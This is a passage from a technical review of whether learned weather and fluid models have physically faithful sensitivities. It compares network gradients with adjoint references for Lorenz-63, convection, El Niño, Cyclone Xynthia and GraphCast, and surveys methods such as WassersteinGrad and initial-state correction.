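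Higgs and colleagues compared explanations and references at 500 states, with nine scores at each state (three inputs for each of three outputs). The magnitudes of the scores had a correlation of 0.86 to 0.99 with the matching reference, except for the α1β0 version of LRP, and only 0.19 to 0.33 with a mismatched one. The signs distinguished the references less clearly, agreeing with the matching one 90–100% of the time and with a mismatched one 65–76% of the time, when guessing would give about 50%. They attribute the agreement with mismatched references to the Lorenz equations fixing the signs of the derivatives. This is only partly convincing, because some derivatives, such as $28 - z$, change sign as the state changes.

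A gradient is a poor estimate of a contribution even when both are exactly right, as the invented climate showed, so the low mismatched correlations do not mean that any method failed. Shapley values estimate contributions, while an adjoint gives gradients, so a researcher who checks one against the other could reject a good explanation or a good network. The choice of baseline can narrow the gap. When Higgs and colleagues drew the replacement values for the Shapley calculation from states close to the current one, the pattern of scores looked much more like that of the gradient.

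The high matched correlations are mostly evidence that the network learned the equations well. If it had learned them perfectly, its gradient would equal the tangent-linear reference and the correlation would be exactly 1, so for this method the whole shortfall comes from what the network learned. But the correlation pools all 500 states, and the largest scores influence it most, so it can be high even if the network's sensitivities are wrong wherever the true ones are small.

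### Why agreement was worse where forecasts were better

A long run of the Lorenz equations traces two lobes, like the wings of a butterfly. A state well inside a lobe keeps circling there for a while, and small changes to it have little effect. Between the lobes, a small change in $x$ or $y$ can determine which lobe the state enters next.

To compare these regions, Higgs and colleagues calculated the cosine similarity between the network's scores and the reference at each state. It is 1 if the two sets of scores are proportional, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are exactly opposite. The group also measured how unevenly the equations stretch small perturbations in different directions, a difference that is greatest in the corridor. For six of the seven methods, explanations were closer to the matching reference where the stretching was more uneven (rank correlations between explanation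 error and unevenness ranged from −0.46 to −0.80). Forecast error tended to increase slightly with unevenness (rank correlation 0.23). The network's explanations were therefore least physical in the lobes, where it tended to forecast best.

In a lobe, nearby states have similar futures, so a network with the wrong sensitivities still forecasts well and training does little to correct them. In the corridor, a network needs roughly the right sensitivities to forecast with any skill. Its errors there are still larger than in a lobe because the system amplifies small mistakes.

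Some of the pattern also comes from cosine similarity. Suppose the true sensitivities to two inputs are (3, 0) in the corridor and (0.3, 0) in a lobe, and the network's second sensitivity is too high by 0.3 in both places. The cosine similarity is 0.995 in the corridor and 0.71 in the lobe, although the error is the same size. An engineer who wants to know how far off the forecast would be after a small disturbance might therefore see no difference between the two regions, but the lobe is clearly worse for someone who wants to know which input matters most.

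In either case, low forecast error at a particular state is not a reason to trust an explanation there. This may also be true in quiet weather, when almost any model forecasts well, but Higgs and colleagues note that nobody has tested this in an operational model.

### Four networks for the same fluid

Lorenz-63 reduces convection to three numbers. *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models* (Chen, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) uses a much fuller version, two-dimensional Rayleigh–Bénard convection, in which a layer of fluid lies between a hot plate below and a cold plate above. Plumes of warm fluid rise while cool fluid sinks. The simulation solves the equations for temperature and velocity on a 128-by-64 grid. In each run, the fluid starts at rest with small random temperature differences. The group used 50 runs for training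 and 20 for testing.

The reference came from the automated adjoint that Skene and Burns built for Dedalus, the software that ran the simulation. This discrete adjoint differentiates the numerical steps the computer takes. A continuous adjoint starts from the original equations and generally does not give the exact gradient of the simulation. With the discrete adjoint, the reference and the training data come from the same system, so differences in resolution or in the physical processes included cannot explain a disagreement.

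Chen and colleagues trained four networks with the same data, error measure and optimiser. Two, FNO and AFNO, process the fields as combinations of waves. The others, Swin Transformer and IFactFormer-RB, use attention, which lets a network learn which distant points to combine. Each network forecasts one step of 0.1 time units and then uses its own output as the next input. Over 100 steps, the average relative error stayed below about 0.12 for all four.

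For the explanation, the group chose the average temperature in a small target region 20 steps ahead and calculated its gradient with respect to the earlier temperature and velocity fields. If $g$ is the adjoint's sensitivity field and $\hat g$ is the network's, the relative error is

$$E = \frac{\lVert \hat g - g \rVert}{\lVert g \rVert}.$$

| Network | Rank by forecast error | Relative error of sensitivity | Cosine similarity to adjoint |
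|---|---|---|---|
| IFactFormer-RB | 1 (best) | About 0.6 | About 0.8 |
| Swin Transformer | 2 | About 2 | About 0.3 |
| AFNO | 3 | About 1.4 | About 0.5 |
| FNO | 4 | About 2 | About 0.3 |

(Sensitivity results are averages over the 20 test runs.)

A map with zero sensitivity everywhere would have a relative error of 1. The maps from three of the four networks had larger errors, so by this measure they were worse than no explanation. Their cosine similarities were still above zero, so they contained some correct information about direction, but a user would have trouble separating it from the rest.

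In one test run, the adjoint's early temperature sensitivity forms a continuous band away from the target, along the side of a plume that later reaches it. This makes physical sense, because warming the fluid there warms the target once the plume arrives. IFactFormer-RB reproduces the band, but Swin Transformer breaks it into patches of both signs, with exaggerated values near the target and little sensitivity along much of the plume's path. Yet Swin Transformer's forecasts over these 20 steps were almost as accurate as IFactFormer-RB's.

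Swin Transformer eventually did worse than AFNO on a second forecast measure, the Nusselt number, which describes how much heat the moving fluid carries between the plates. This was some warning, but the differences were modest, and a single number for the whole fluid could not have shown which dependencies were wrong.

The network that forecast best also did best on sensitivity, so the two may well be related. Four networks are too few to show how closely, or to attribute the differences to particular designs. Chen and colleagues suggest that Swin Transformer's division of the field into windows fragments its sensitivities, but they call this a hypothesis, since the networks may also differ in size, smoothness and how training progressed.

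### Checking gradients with finite perturbations

The poor maps could have been a fault of the explanation method, since gradients can be noisy and describe only infinitesimal changes. A finite-perturbation check, the direct test of gradients described earlier, tests for this. For a small but finite change $\delta x$ in the initial state, a correct gradient should satisfy

$$J(x + \delta x) - J(x) \approx \sum_i \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i}\,\delta x_i.$$

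Chen and colleagues did this with perturbations of different sizes, in all four networks and in the original simulation. The adjoint predicted the simulation's response well except for the largest perturbations, so the linear approximation was adequate. Each network's gradient also closely predicted that network's own response. But the networks' responses differed from the simulation's by much more than the error of the linear approximation. IFactFormer-RB was again the closest to the simulation, followed by AFNO, FNO and Swin Transformer.

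The explanations were therefore faithful to a network that had learned the wrong physics. When Swin Transformer's gradient has the wrong sign at a patch of fluid, warming that patch pushes the network's forecast in the wrong direction. A better explanation method would not help, because any faithful explanation would include the same unphysical response.

This also affects users who never look at an explanation. Because forecasters do not know the true initial state exactly, they often run a model from many slightly different initial states and use the spread of the results to measure uncertainty. Swin Transformer would produce the wrong spread from the same initial uncertainty. Data assimilation has a similar problem when it uses a network's gradient to correct the initial state.

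### Why accurate training leaves the gradient free

Training usually compares forecasts with recorded states but doesn't compare derivatives. A network that returns $f(x) + 0.01\sin(100x)$ instead of $f(x)$ is never wrong by more than 0.01, but its slope can be wrong by 1. The problem is worse if the training states lie on a thin surface, as the Lorenz states nearly do, because they then contain little information about what happens when a state moves off it.

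Park, Yang and Chandramoorthy (2024), in *When are dynamical systems learned from time series data statistically accurate?*, demonstrated the effect on Lorenz-63. One of their networks had an average relative error below 5% on 8,000 test points, but produced long runs unlike those of the real system. They compared its Lyapunov exponents, the average rates at which small perturbations grow or shrink, with the true values of about 0.9, 0 and −14.5. The network's first exponent was close, but its last, which describes how quickly states return to the butterfly-shaped attractor, was wrong. Adding the true Jacobian to the training target reduced the combined error in the three exponents from 9.7 to 0.01. Including states away from the attractor in the training data did not fix the long-run statistics, so a lack of variety in the data cannot be the whole explanation.

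*Second-order consistency for learning chaotic dynamics via randomized Jacobian matching* (Kang, Nguyen and Bui-Thanh, 2026) reports an even larger failure in a network trained on single steps of 0.01. Nearby states separate by less than 1% in such a step, so the training data contain little information about how perturbations grow. The squared error of the network's Jacobian on unseen states was 388, compared with 0.007 after training that included the Jacobian. Higgs and colleagues' network may have learned better sensitivities partly because it had to forecast 25 steps at once. If so, the length of the training forecast can make two accurate forecasters of the same three equations differ greatly in physical fidelity.

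Training on derivatives takes a lot of computation for larger systems. The convection grid holds about 24,600 values of temperature and velocity, so a full Jacobian has about 600 million entries. Behroozi, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity-Constrained Neural Operators for Data-Efficient Forward and Inverse Modeling*, avoid most of this computation by comparing a few randomly chosen rows of the Jacobian at each training step. They applied the method to the 2011 Tohoku tsunami, using early readings from a few gauges to reconstruct how the seafloor had moved and then forecasting the waves. Across their tests, training on derivatives improved forecasts but improved reconstructions of the inputs more, as one would expect, because the reconstruction follows the network's gradient at every step.

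The remedy needs a differentiable simulation, so it can be used mainly where the equations are already known. Chen and colleagues leave open whether it would improve the sensitivities of networks like theirs without making the forecasts worse.

### El Niño forecasts without an adjoint

Most forecasting models have no matching adjoint. The second half of the convection paper examines one of these, a network called CTEFNet that forecasts El Niño. *Towards Long-Range ENSO Prediction with an Explainable Deep Learning Model* (Chen, Cui and colleagues, 2025) introduced the network. It takes 12 months of maps of nine quantities, including sea surface temperature, ocean heat content and wind stress, and forecasts the Niño 3.4 index for the next 24 months. The index measures how unusually warm part of the tropical Pacific is. CTEFNet's forecasts keep a correlation above 0.5 with observations for up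 to 20 months.

The 2025 paper interpreted the network's gradients as physical precursors of El Niño and took their agreement with theory as a sign that the network represents the key processes. The 2026 paper, which has the same first author, is more cautious. It says this interpretation assumes that a skilful model's sensitivities match those of the physical system, and that the convection experiment shows that this assumption is unsafe. Chen and colleagues therefore kept the trained network and checked its gradients in three indirect ways.

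They first checked whether the gradients were consistent across the 11 El Niño events between 1980 and 2021. They kept only the map points where the average sensitivity differed significantly from zero, then repeated the averaging with one event left out each time. The main patterns remained even when the omitted event was one of the very strong ones (1982–83, 1997–98 or 2015–16), so they don't come from a single unusual year. This consistency is only weak evidence that the gradients are physically meaningful, because all 11 maps come from the same network. A linear model has the same gradient for every input, so its maps would be perfectly consistent even if every weight were physically wrong.

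The group next checked the gradients with finite perturbations, altering sea surface temperature and wind together to follow the anomalies observed in each event. This is more realistic than changing one grid point at a time. They did this in the eastern tropical Pacific, the tropical North Atlantic and the tropical Indian Ocean, and the change in the forecast index closely matched the gradient's prediction in each region. But the check shows only that the gradients describe CTEFNet. Swin Transformer's gradients passed the same kind of check in the convection experiment, where the adjoint showed that they were physically wrong.

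The last check compared the maps with established theory. About nine months ahead, warmer water in the eastern Pacific and stronger westerly winds over the tropical Pacific raise the forecast. This fits the Bjerknes feedback, in which warming in the east weakens the trade winds and so lets more warm water move east. Cooler water in the tropical North Atlantic also raises the forecast, and earlier research suggests it does so through changes in rainfall and winds.

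This is a test of plausibility. Climate scientists have proposed links to El Niño from the Atlantic and Indian Oceans as well as the Pacific, so the literature could have supported many different maps. Writing down the expected signs, regions and months before calculating the gradients would have been a more demanding test. Chen and colleagues also report that La Niña's sensitivity patterns are broadly the reverse of El Niño's. That makes sense if the calculation explains the strength of the cooling. If it explains the index itself, the reversal is a warning sign, because the Bjerknes feedback amplifies both warm and cold anomalies and should give the eastern Pacific the same sign in both cases.

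The three checks don't establish whether cool Atlantic water helps cause El Niño or only tends to accompany something else that does. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this when they describe the result as consistency with known dynamics, not direct validation. CTEFNet was also trained on simulations from 18 climate models, so it may have inherited any error they share.

Those climate models allow a further test that doesn't need an adjoint. Researchers could rerun one of them many times with a slightly cooler North Atlantic, average out the random weather, and compare the change in the Niño 3.4 index with the change CTEFNet predicts for the same cooling. A clear mismatch would show that CTEFNet had not learned the climate model's response correctly. A match would be evidence that it had, though not that the climate model represents the ocean correctly.

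### How far small systems generalise

Higgs and colleagues call Lorenz-63 a best case. Its equations are exact, its three variables are fully observed, and their network trained on 128,000 states. The convection networks trained on about 17,500 states from 50 runs, and each state contains more values than there were states. Neighbouring points in a fluid are similar, so the networks did not need to learn every value separately, but many possible perturbations must still have been absent from the data. This may be why sensitivities were mostly right for Lorenz-63 but mostly wrong for three of the four convection networks. Weather models have far more variables than either system, and weather records contain measurement errors.

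The failures therefore generalise better than the successes. One accurate network with wrong sensitivities refutes the idea that accuracy guarantees physical fidelity, and there is no obvious reason why noisier data and more variables would make it true. But a correlation of 0.99 in a three-variable system is weak evidence of what to expect from a weather model. The specific rankings do not carry over either. Swin Transformer did poorly on one fluid at one setting, and a different version of the same design might do well on the atmosphere.

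A remedy that works in a small system can fail in a larger one. For Lorenz-63, Kang and colleagues found that matching the Jacobian at the training states was enough to reproduce the butterfly-shaped attractor. They also tested Lorenz-96, a model with 396 variables that imitates large atmospheric waves coupled to small, fast ones. When they increased the forcing beyond the values used in training, networks trained with first derivatives alone drifted into violent states that Lorenz-96 itself does not have. Methods that also constrained how the Jacobian changes from state to state stayed accurate. This was still an easy version of the problem, because the network had to learn only one term of the equations.

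The adjoint becomes a worse standard as forecasts get longer. In Lorenz-63, small perturbations grow on average by a factor of $e^{0.9t}$, which is about 1.25 over the 0.25 time units that Higgs and colleagues used, but about 8,000 over 10 time units. Over the longer period, the exact gradient predicts enormous responses that no perturbation of ordinary size would produce, because the system stays on a bounded, butterfly-shaped attractor. A network trained to minimise average squared error would do better to forecast something close to an average of the possible outcomes, which changes much less when the starting state is perturbed. Such a network would disagree with the adjoint, but would not necessarily be wrong about any change that matters to a user. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem in the convection experiment by confirming that the adjoint still predicted the simulation's response.

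Adjoints also exist for some physics-based weather models, but these models only approximate the atmosphere and differ from the learned models in resolution, variables and physical processes. A disagreement between the two may therefore come from an error in either model.

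## Global weather models compared with physics-based sensitivities

Two research groups have compared learned global weather models with physics-based adjoints, which trace a forecast's sensitivity backward through a model's equations. One group concluded that its model had learned physically meaningful relationships, while the other found its model's sensitivities too unphysical to use for correcting forecasts. The groups tested different models over different periods, and neither reference adjoint describes the atmosphere exactly.

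### Cyclone Xynthia

*Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?* (Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues, 2025) uses a 2014 study of the storm Xynthia as the reference for SFNO, a learned global model. In the 2014 study, James Doyle and colleagues examined the storm with the adjoint of COAMPS, a physics-based regional model. Doyle is a co-author of both papers. Xynthia, which killed more than 50 people in western Europe in February 2010, formed south of the Azores on the edge of an atmospheric river and reached the Bay of Biscay about a day and a half later.

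SFNO forecasts 73 variables in six-hour steps, on a grid with points a quarter of a degree apart. It descends from AFNO, one of the networks with poor sensitivities in the convection experiment. The group ran it for six steps, or 36 hours, and explained the average kinetic energy of the wind over the Bay of Biscay:

$$K = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(u_i^2 + v_i^2\right).$$

Here $u_i$ and $v_i$ are the eastward and northward wind at each of the $N$ grid points in the bay. Backpropagation gave the gradient of $K$ with respect to every variable at every point of the initial state.

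In both models, the sensitivity to moisture peaked in a filament about 40 kilometres wide inside the atmospheric river. More moisture there strengthened the later winds, while more moisture on either side weakened them, so a sharper moisture contrast made a stronger storm. The temperature sensitivities followed the same filament. For the northward wind, both maps had an S-shaped pattern west of Portugal. When the forecast length increased from 24 to 48 hours, SFNO's sensitive areas moved further west, as expected where the prevailing winds carry disturbances east.

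SFNO's maps were coarser than those from COAMPS and had lower peaks, but their total sensitivity was about as large. The network therefore spread its sensitivity over more places, some of them probably irrelevant. Baño-Medina and colleagues attribute the coarseness to learned models resolving less detail than their grids suggest. *WP-MIP* (McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of forecasts from weather centres on several continents, supports this explanation. It found that learned models make highly accurate ten-day forecasts but smooth the weather unphysically.

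SFNO's forecast of low-level winds also responded to humidity high in the atmosphere 36 hours earlier. The group knows of no physical link between the two and suspects a spurious correlation.

SFNO is most sensitive to geopotential, which describes the height of a surface of constant pressure. COAMPS calculates geopotential from its other variables, so its adjoint has no separate geopotential map to compare with SFNO's. SFNO receives geopotential as an input alongside temperature and wind. These inputs contain much of the same information, because the vertical distance between two pressure surfaces depends on the temperature of the air between them. As with the overlapping solar parameters, a network can rely more on one input and less on another with little effect on accuracy. Baño-Medina and colleagues found the same dominance of geopotential in two typhoons and think it partly masks the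 influence of the other variables.

The paper describes the comparison as purely qualitative. The two models started from different analyses of the weather and used different grids, and some of the maps show different quantities, such as relative humidity for SFNO and specific humidity for COAMPS. The description of the results as "remarkably similar" is therefore a judgement by eye. The similarity is still hard to dismiss as luck, because the pattern is intricate and SFNO never had access to the adjoint. The storm was in SFNO's training data, but it made up only 0.01% of the samples.

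### Perturbing the storm

The group then changed SFNO's initial state in the direction of the gradient. For each variable at each point, the change was

$$\Delta x_i = 0.4\, w_i\, \frac{\partial K}{\partial x_i},$$

where $w_i$ is the square of the difference between the variable's forecast and initial values. This gives larger changes to variables that vary more. The factor of 0.4 keeps the changes within typical errors in the initial state, at most about 1 metre per second for wind and 1°C for temperature.

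The storm's kinetic energy peaked above 200 m²/s². Adding the perturbation raised the energy by up to 70 m²/s² in places, and subtracting it lowered the energy by about as much. Moving the perturbation 20 degrees west, or 20 degrees west and 25 degrees north, barely changed the forecast.

These results are less informative about physics than they seem. To a first approximation, the change in $K$ is

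$$\Delta K \approx \sum_i \frac{\partial K}{\partial x_i}\,\Delta x_i = 0.4 \sum_i w_i \left(\frac{\partial K}{\partial x_i}\right)^2,$$

which cannot be negative. A small enough perturbation built this way strengthens the storm in any differentiable model, however wrong its physics. The experiment confirms that the gradient describes SFNO, which the finite-perturbation checks on the convection networks also did for theirs.

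The shape of the response gives some evidence of how well SFNO has learned the physics. The disturbance grew and travelled with the low-pressure system, as in COAMPS, but changed the surface pressure less. Wind and pressure are closely linked in a real storm, so the weaker pressure response may mean that SFNO has not fully learned this link. A harder test would be to put SFNO's perturbation into COAMPS. If the storm there grew about as much as it did with COAMPS's own perturbation, the gradient would have identified something that also matters under the physical equations.

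A neural network's gradient is its own adjoint and is just as much a linear approximation as the adjoint of a physics-based model. It is therefore misleading for Baño-Medina and colleagues to say that SFNO's gradients, unlike an adjoint, are not constrained by assumptions of linearity. SFNO's advantage is convenience, since its sensitivities took minutes to compute on one processor and did not require a hand-written adjoint.

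### One point in the jet stream

Tian, Holdaway and Kleist (2024; journal version 2026) reached a much more negative conclusion in *Exploring the Use of Machine Learning Weather Models in Data Assimilation*. They work at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and wanted to know whether learned models could replace physics-based ones in 4D-Var. 4D-Var is a form of data assimilation that repeatedly adjusts the initial state to fit observations taken over several hours, using an adjoint to decide what to change.

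The models tested were GraphCast, a learned model from Google DeepMind, and NeuralGCM, a hybrid that solves the equations of air motion and uses neural networks for processes too small for its grid, such as cloud formation. The reference was MPAS-A, a physics-based global model. All the tests covered six hours on 1 January 2022.

The first test changed the eastward wind at a single point in the core of a jet stream. GraphCast and MPAS-A both produced a wave downstream, but with different strengths and over different distances. Unlike MPAS-A, GraphCast also kept a strong disturbance at the original point, extending above and below it. Air in a jet of 50 metres per second travels more than 1,000 kilometres in six hours, so most of the disturbance should have moved away from that point.

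GraphCast's design is a likely cause. The network calculates a change in the weather and adds it to the latest state, so a disturbance stays in place unless the network has learned to subtract it. A sudden jump in wind at one grid point is also physically unrealistic, and the network would have learned little from its training data about how to move one. Tian and colleagues did not test either explanation.

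The second test used the adjoints to map how sensitive the forecast temperature at the same point was to conditions six hours earlier.

| Earlier variable | GraphCast compared with MPAS-A |
|---|---|
| Temperature | No upstream sensitivity, only a strong signal at the point itself |
| Eastward wind | Similar upstream pattern and strength, but noisier, with a spurious signal at the point |
| Specific humidity | Upstream pattern over a similar distance, but about ten times as strong, with a spurious signal at the point |

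NeuralGCM did better. Its maps had recognisable upstream patterns, as expected from a model that solves the equations of motion, but they also had noise at various heights, especially in temperature. Tian and colleagues think the noise comes from the model's neural networks.

An error in the gradient calculation cannot explain GraphCast's results. For small perturbations, its tangent-linear model closely matched the change in its actual forecast. The group also checked the adjoint against the tangent-linear model using an identity that must hold for any vectors $a$ and $b$:

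$$(L a)\cdot b = a \cdot (L^{\mathsf T} b).$$

The two sides agreed to 15 digits. GraphCast's sensitivities are therefore faithful to GraphCast, and the question is whether they are physical.

According to Tian and colleagues, a weather centre that used GraphCast's adjoint to assimilate a single observation could improve the fit to that observation but add noise far away, and the overall forecast could get worse.

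### Why the verdicts differ

| | Xynthia study | Tian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Learned model | SFNO | GraphCast and NeuralGCM |
| Forecast length | 36 hours | 6 hours |
| Quantity explained | Average kinetic energy over a bay | Temperature at one point |
| Reference adjoint | Includes clouds, rain and deep convection | Covers only air motion on the model's grid |
| Purpose | Find out whether the main patterns are physical | Decide whether the adjoint is safe for data assimilation |

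The averaging alone could account for much of the difference in noise. The Bay of Biscay box contains about 500 of SFNO's grid points, so errors that vary from point to point largely cancel in the gradient of the average, but they remain visible when the target is a single point. The spurious signal at the perturbed point would also be hard to see in the Xynthia maps, because the storm began far from the bay.

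The choice of reference model matters most for moisture. Water vapour strengthens a storm by releasing heat as it condenses. COAMPS's adjoint includes this process, and moisture was the main influence on Xynthia in its results. MPAS-A's adjoint omits condensation, convection and radiation because they are highly nonlinear and their adjoints are difficult to write. Its sensitivity to humidity would therefore be low even where the true sensitivity is high. GraphCast was trained on records of the real atmosphere, which reflect the effects of condensation, so some of the tenfold difference may be an error in the MPAS-A reference.

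The missing processes probably don't explain all of the difference. Tian and colleagues chose some of their cases to limit the effect of those processes, and GraphCast's strongest humidity signals were mostly above the jet, where the air holds very little water. Sensitivity per gram of water can be enormous in air that contains only a few thousandths of a gram per kilogram, even though no realistic change in humidity there would affect the forecast much. Multiplying each sensitivity by the typical variation in humidity at that height would show how much of the signal matters.

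Other evidence suggests that humidity is a weak point for GraphCast. *PhysMetrics.Weather* (2026), a set of tests of physical consistency, found that GraphCast's forecasts keep less fine detail in humidity than in kinetic energy. However, a model can blur humidity in its forecasts without being too sensitive to humidity in its inputs.

The choice of learned model is probably not the main reason for the disagreement, because GraphCast has also done well over longer periods. *Machine Learning Forecast Sensitivity*, a set of workshop slides by Doyle and Lloveras (2026), shows its sensitivities beside those of COAMPS for 48-hour rainfall in the California floods of February 2019. The slides also report correlations of 0.7 or more between learned and physics-based sensitivities in over 100 cases. That is a much larger sample than one storm or one January day, but the slides omit the variables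 and the method used to calculate the correlations. A correlation of 0.7 also leaves about half of the variation unexplained.

The two groups differ more in their conclusions than in their findings. Both saw realistic upstream patterns in the wind and spurious signals at some heights. A forecaster who wants to know which region influenced a storm can tolerate some noise, but a data assimilation system applies the whole gradient, including the noise.

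Neither comparison can measure how closely a learned model matches the atmosphere. In the convection experiment, Chen and colleagues had the exact adjoint of the simulation that produced their training data. But SFNO and GraphCast were trained on a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather, and no adjoint exists for the real atmosphere. Running several physics-based adjoints for the same storm would at least show how much they differ. If SFNO differed from COAMPS no more than another physics-based model did, the difference would be little reason to doubt SFNO.

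### When noise moves the highlighted region

These maps are often noisy. The usual remedy, SmoothGrad, averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the input. This works if the noise makes each part of the map a little too strong or too weak. Essafouri, Raynaud and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad*, found that in a weather network the noise moves the highlighted region instead.

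One study used a network that forecasts the weather over France in one-hour steps on a 2.5-kilometre grid, and explained its rainfall forecasts around Paris in terms of the eastward wind at jet-stream height. With moderate noise, the forecast error rose by less than 1%, but the centre of the region highlighted by the explanation moved by 10 to 15 kilometres on average. Over a five-hour forecast, in which the network uses its own output as input, the displacement reached about 115 kilometres.

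One cause is max pooling, a step in many convolutional networks that keeps only the largest value in each small window. If two neighbouring values are 5.0 and 4.9, the network passes on 5.0, and backpropagation sends the whole gradient to that location. If noise then raises the second value to 5.1, the output changes by only 0.1, but the whole gradient moves to the neighbouring location. Attention can have a similar effect over longer distances. The weights that determine which points a network combines also determine where the gradient goes, so noise that changes the weights can redirect it. The paper derives the effect for convolutional layers and offers a less formal argument for attention.

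Averaging is then misleading. If the gradient peaks at kilometre 10 in one noisy copy and at kilometre 14 in another, the average has two peaks of half the height. With 20 copies, the average is spread over a wide area.

WassersteinGrad averages the positions. It first converts each gradient map $G_i$ into a distribution that adds up to one:

$$\mu_i(u) = \frac{|G_i(u)|}{\sum_v |G_i(v)|},$$

where $u$ is a location. It then looks for the distribution that is closest to all of them:

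$$\mu^* = \arg\min_{\mu} \sum_i W_2^2(\mu, \mu_i).$$

The Wasserstein distance $W_2$ compares two distributions as if they were piles of sand. Its square is the smallest possible sum of the squared distances that the grains move when one pile is reshaped into the other. Under this distance, the best compromise between single peaks at kilometres 10 and 14 is one peak at kilometre 12. The method takes about twice as long as SmoothGrad, and it uses a slightly blurred version of the distance that is much faster to compute.

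Essafouri and colleagues tested it on 100 cases of heavy rain around Paris. For one-hour forecasts, the pattern of its explanations was about 21 times as stable as SmoothGrad's under small changes in the input. In a deletion test on five-hour forecasts, it scored 0.762 and SmoothGrad scored 0.757. That difference is smaller than the standard errors of about 0.016, so there is no good evidence that the method makes explanations more faithful.

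The stability may even be a drawback. In the example with two peaks, the compromise marks kilometre 12, where the network was not sensitive to the wind in either copy. If the network's sensitivity really does jump when the wind changes slightly, a user who sees one steady region will not learn this.

Taking absolute values also discards the sign. If stronger wind at some point raises the rainfall in one copy and lowers it by the same amount in another, SmoothGrad scores that point zero, while WassersteinGrad treats the two copies as agreeing. The finished map does not show whether a stronger jet would bring more or less rain. A second version multiplies the map by the original gradient, which restores both the sign and that gradient's dependence on the exact input.

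The paper calls the displaced regions physically incorrect, but it has no adjoint or other reference to show which location is right. The noise is also unphysical. Its standard deviation is a fifth of the wind field's range, so if the wind varied by 50 metres per second across the map, neighbouring points 2.5 kilometres apart would receive independent errors of about 10 metres per second. A related poster by Essafouri, Seznec and colleagues, *A Framework for Explainable AI in Weather Forecasting*, acknowledges that such noise creates physically impossible states and proposes realistic perturbations based on past weather. Trying these would be a useful next experiment, because if the highlighted region stayed in place, the displacement would mostly be a side effect of the noise.

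### Correcting the initial state

A gradient can also be used to change a forecast. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, took 732 initial states from the year 2020 and adjusted each one to make GraphCast's forecast match what the weather later did. If $\mathcal L$ is the forecast error and $\eta$ the step size, the basic update is

$$x_{\text{new}} = x - \eta\,\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial x}.$$

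The procedure starts with the first two days of the forecast and repeats the update up to 100 times. It then lengthens the forecast by three days and starts again from the improved state, continuing until the forecast covers two weeks. Because it recalculates the gradient after every update, it can account for nonlinear effects that a single gradient misses.

The corrections were about as large as typical errors in the initial state, yet they reduced the squared error at ten days by 86% on average and by at least 77% in every case. For 61 of the dates, the researchers extended the procedure to 32 days, and the forecasts kept useful skill for 27.5 days, beyond the usual estimated limit of about two weeks. The procedure can't yet be used for forecasting because it requires data on the weather being predicted.

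The 86% also does not show that the corrected states are closer to the truth. Suppose a storm moves 1,000 kilometres in a day, but a model moves it only 900. If the storm starts 100 kilometres too far ahead, this model forecasts its final position correctly, even though the original starting position was right. In a model that moves the storm at the correct speed, the same correction causes an error of 100 kilometres.

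Vonich and Hakim therefore gave the corrected states to Pangu-Weather, a learned model with a different design. Pangu-Weather's error fell by at most 21%, at four days, compared with 62% for GraphCast, and some of its forecasts got worse. They conclude that the corrections both improve the initial state and compensate for GraphCast's own errors.

The real improvement is probably larger than 21%. GraphCast takes two states six hours apart as input, but Pangu-Weather takes only one, so it received half of each correction. Pangu-Weather also has no input for vertical wind, and the researchers had to interpolate the corrected states to its finer grid. However, both models were trained on the same reanalysis and may share some errors, so a correction can transfer between them without being physically right. Vonich and Hakim suggest trying the corrected states in physics-based models, which would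 be a better test.

Their earlier study of the 2021 heatwave in the Pacific Northwest found that Pangu-Weather improved about as much as GraphCast, which they took as a sign that model error was unimportant. The larger sample overturned that conclusion. The results for Xynthia and the January jet stream warrant caution too, since each is a single case.

The average correction has some independent support. It strengthens the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics, and weather-balloon measurements suggest that the reanalysis underestimates part of this flow. But adding the average correction alone reduced the error by only 1–2%. Nearly all the improvement came from adjustments specific to each date, which the balloon evidence does not cover. The variation in the corrections also contains a faint web-like pattern that matches the mesh on which GraphCast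 does its calculations. This pattern must come from the model, because the atmosphere has no such mesh.

The procedure resembles an adversarial attack, which uses a network's gradient to find a tiny change in the input that produces a chosen wrong answer. Vonich and Hakim argue that their procedure differs because it reduces the error, while attacks increase it. This argument is weak, since a targeted attack also reduces the distance to a chosen output. Their better argument is that the corrected forecast has to match 56 successive weather maps over two weeks, which a spurious correction is less likely to do than to produce a single chosen label. Comparing the corrected states with observations that the reanalysis didn't use would help show how much of each correction is real.

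Doyle and Lloveras used the same method on Storm Pedro, which brought floods to France in February 2026. They traced GraphCast's five-day error to upstream features, including troughs in the jet stream, and propose using such results to decide where research aircraft should take measurements. They describe the sensitivities as valid for ten days or more, but physics-based adjoints are not valid for that long and so cannot be used to check them over that period. Researchers could also check the sensitivities using measurements from the more than 20 flights made in the week before and during the storm. They could remove the measurements from the sensitive regions, rerun the forecast, and see whether its error increases more than when they remove the same number from elsewhere.

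### Looking inside the network

All of these methods treat the network as a link between inputs and outputs. Some researchers have begun to study the values that it calculates in between. Craig, Selz and colleagues (2026), in *The physics of AI weather models*, compared the internal values of different learned models using centred kernel alignment. This method runs two networks on the same set of weather states and records, for every pair of states, how similar each network's internal values are. If $K$ and $M$ are the two resulting tables, after centring, the alignment is

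$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{ij} K_{ij} M_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij} M_{ij}^2}}.$$

The similarity score for two networks is 1 if both treat the same states as alike, even if they store the information in completely different ways. Craig and colleagues found evidence that learned weather models represent the atmosphere similarly despite their different designs. In GraphCast and Aurora, the early layers make changes on large scales and the later layers on smaller ones.

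One ambitious proposal is that the internal values at each mesh point act like the position of a particle, and the layers move all the particles towards the minimum of a learned quantity that resembles energy. The progression from large to small scales is consistent with this idea, but a network could work in that order for many other reasons. A stronger test would be to estimate the energy from some forecasts and check whether it falls from layer to layer in others.

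Similar representations are also weak evidence of correct physics. Networks trained on the same reanalysis can share its errors, just as retrained networks can agree on a wrong attribution. The comparison also uses only the weather states that researchers feed in, so two networks could align closely and still respond differently to a small disturbance.

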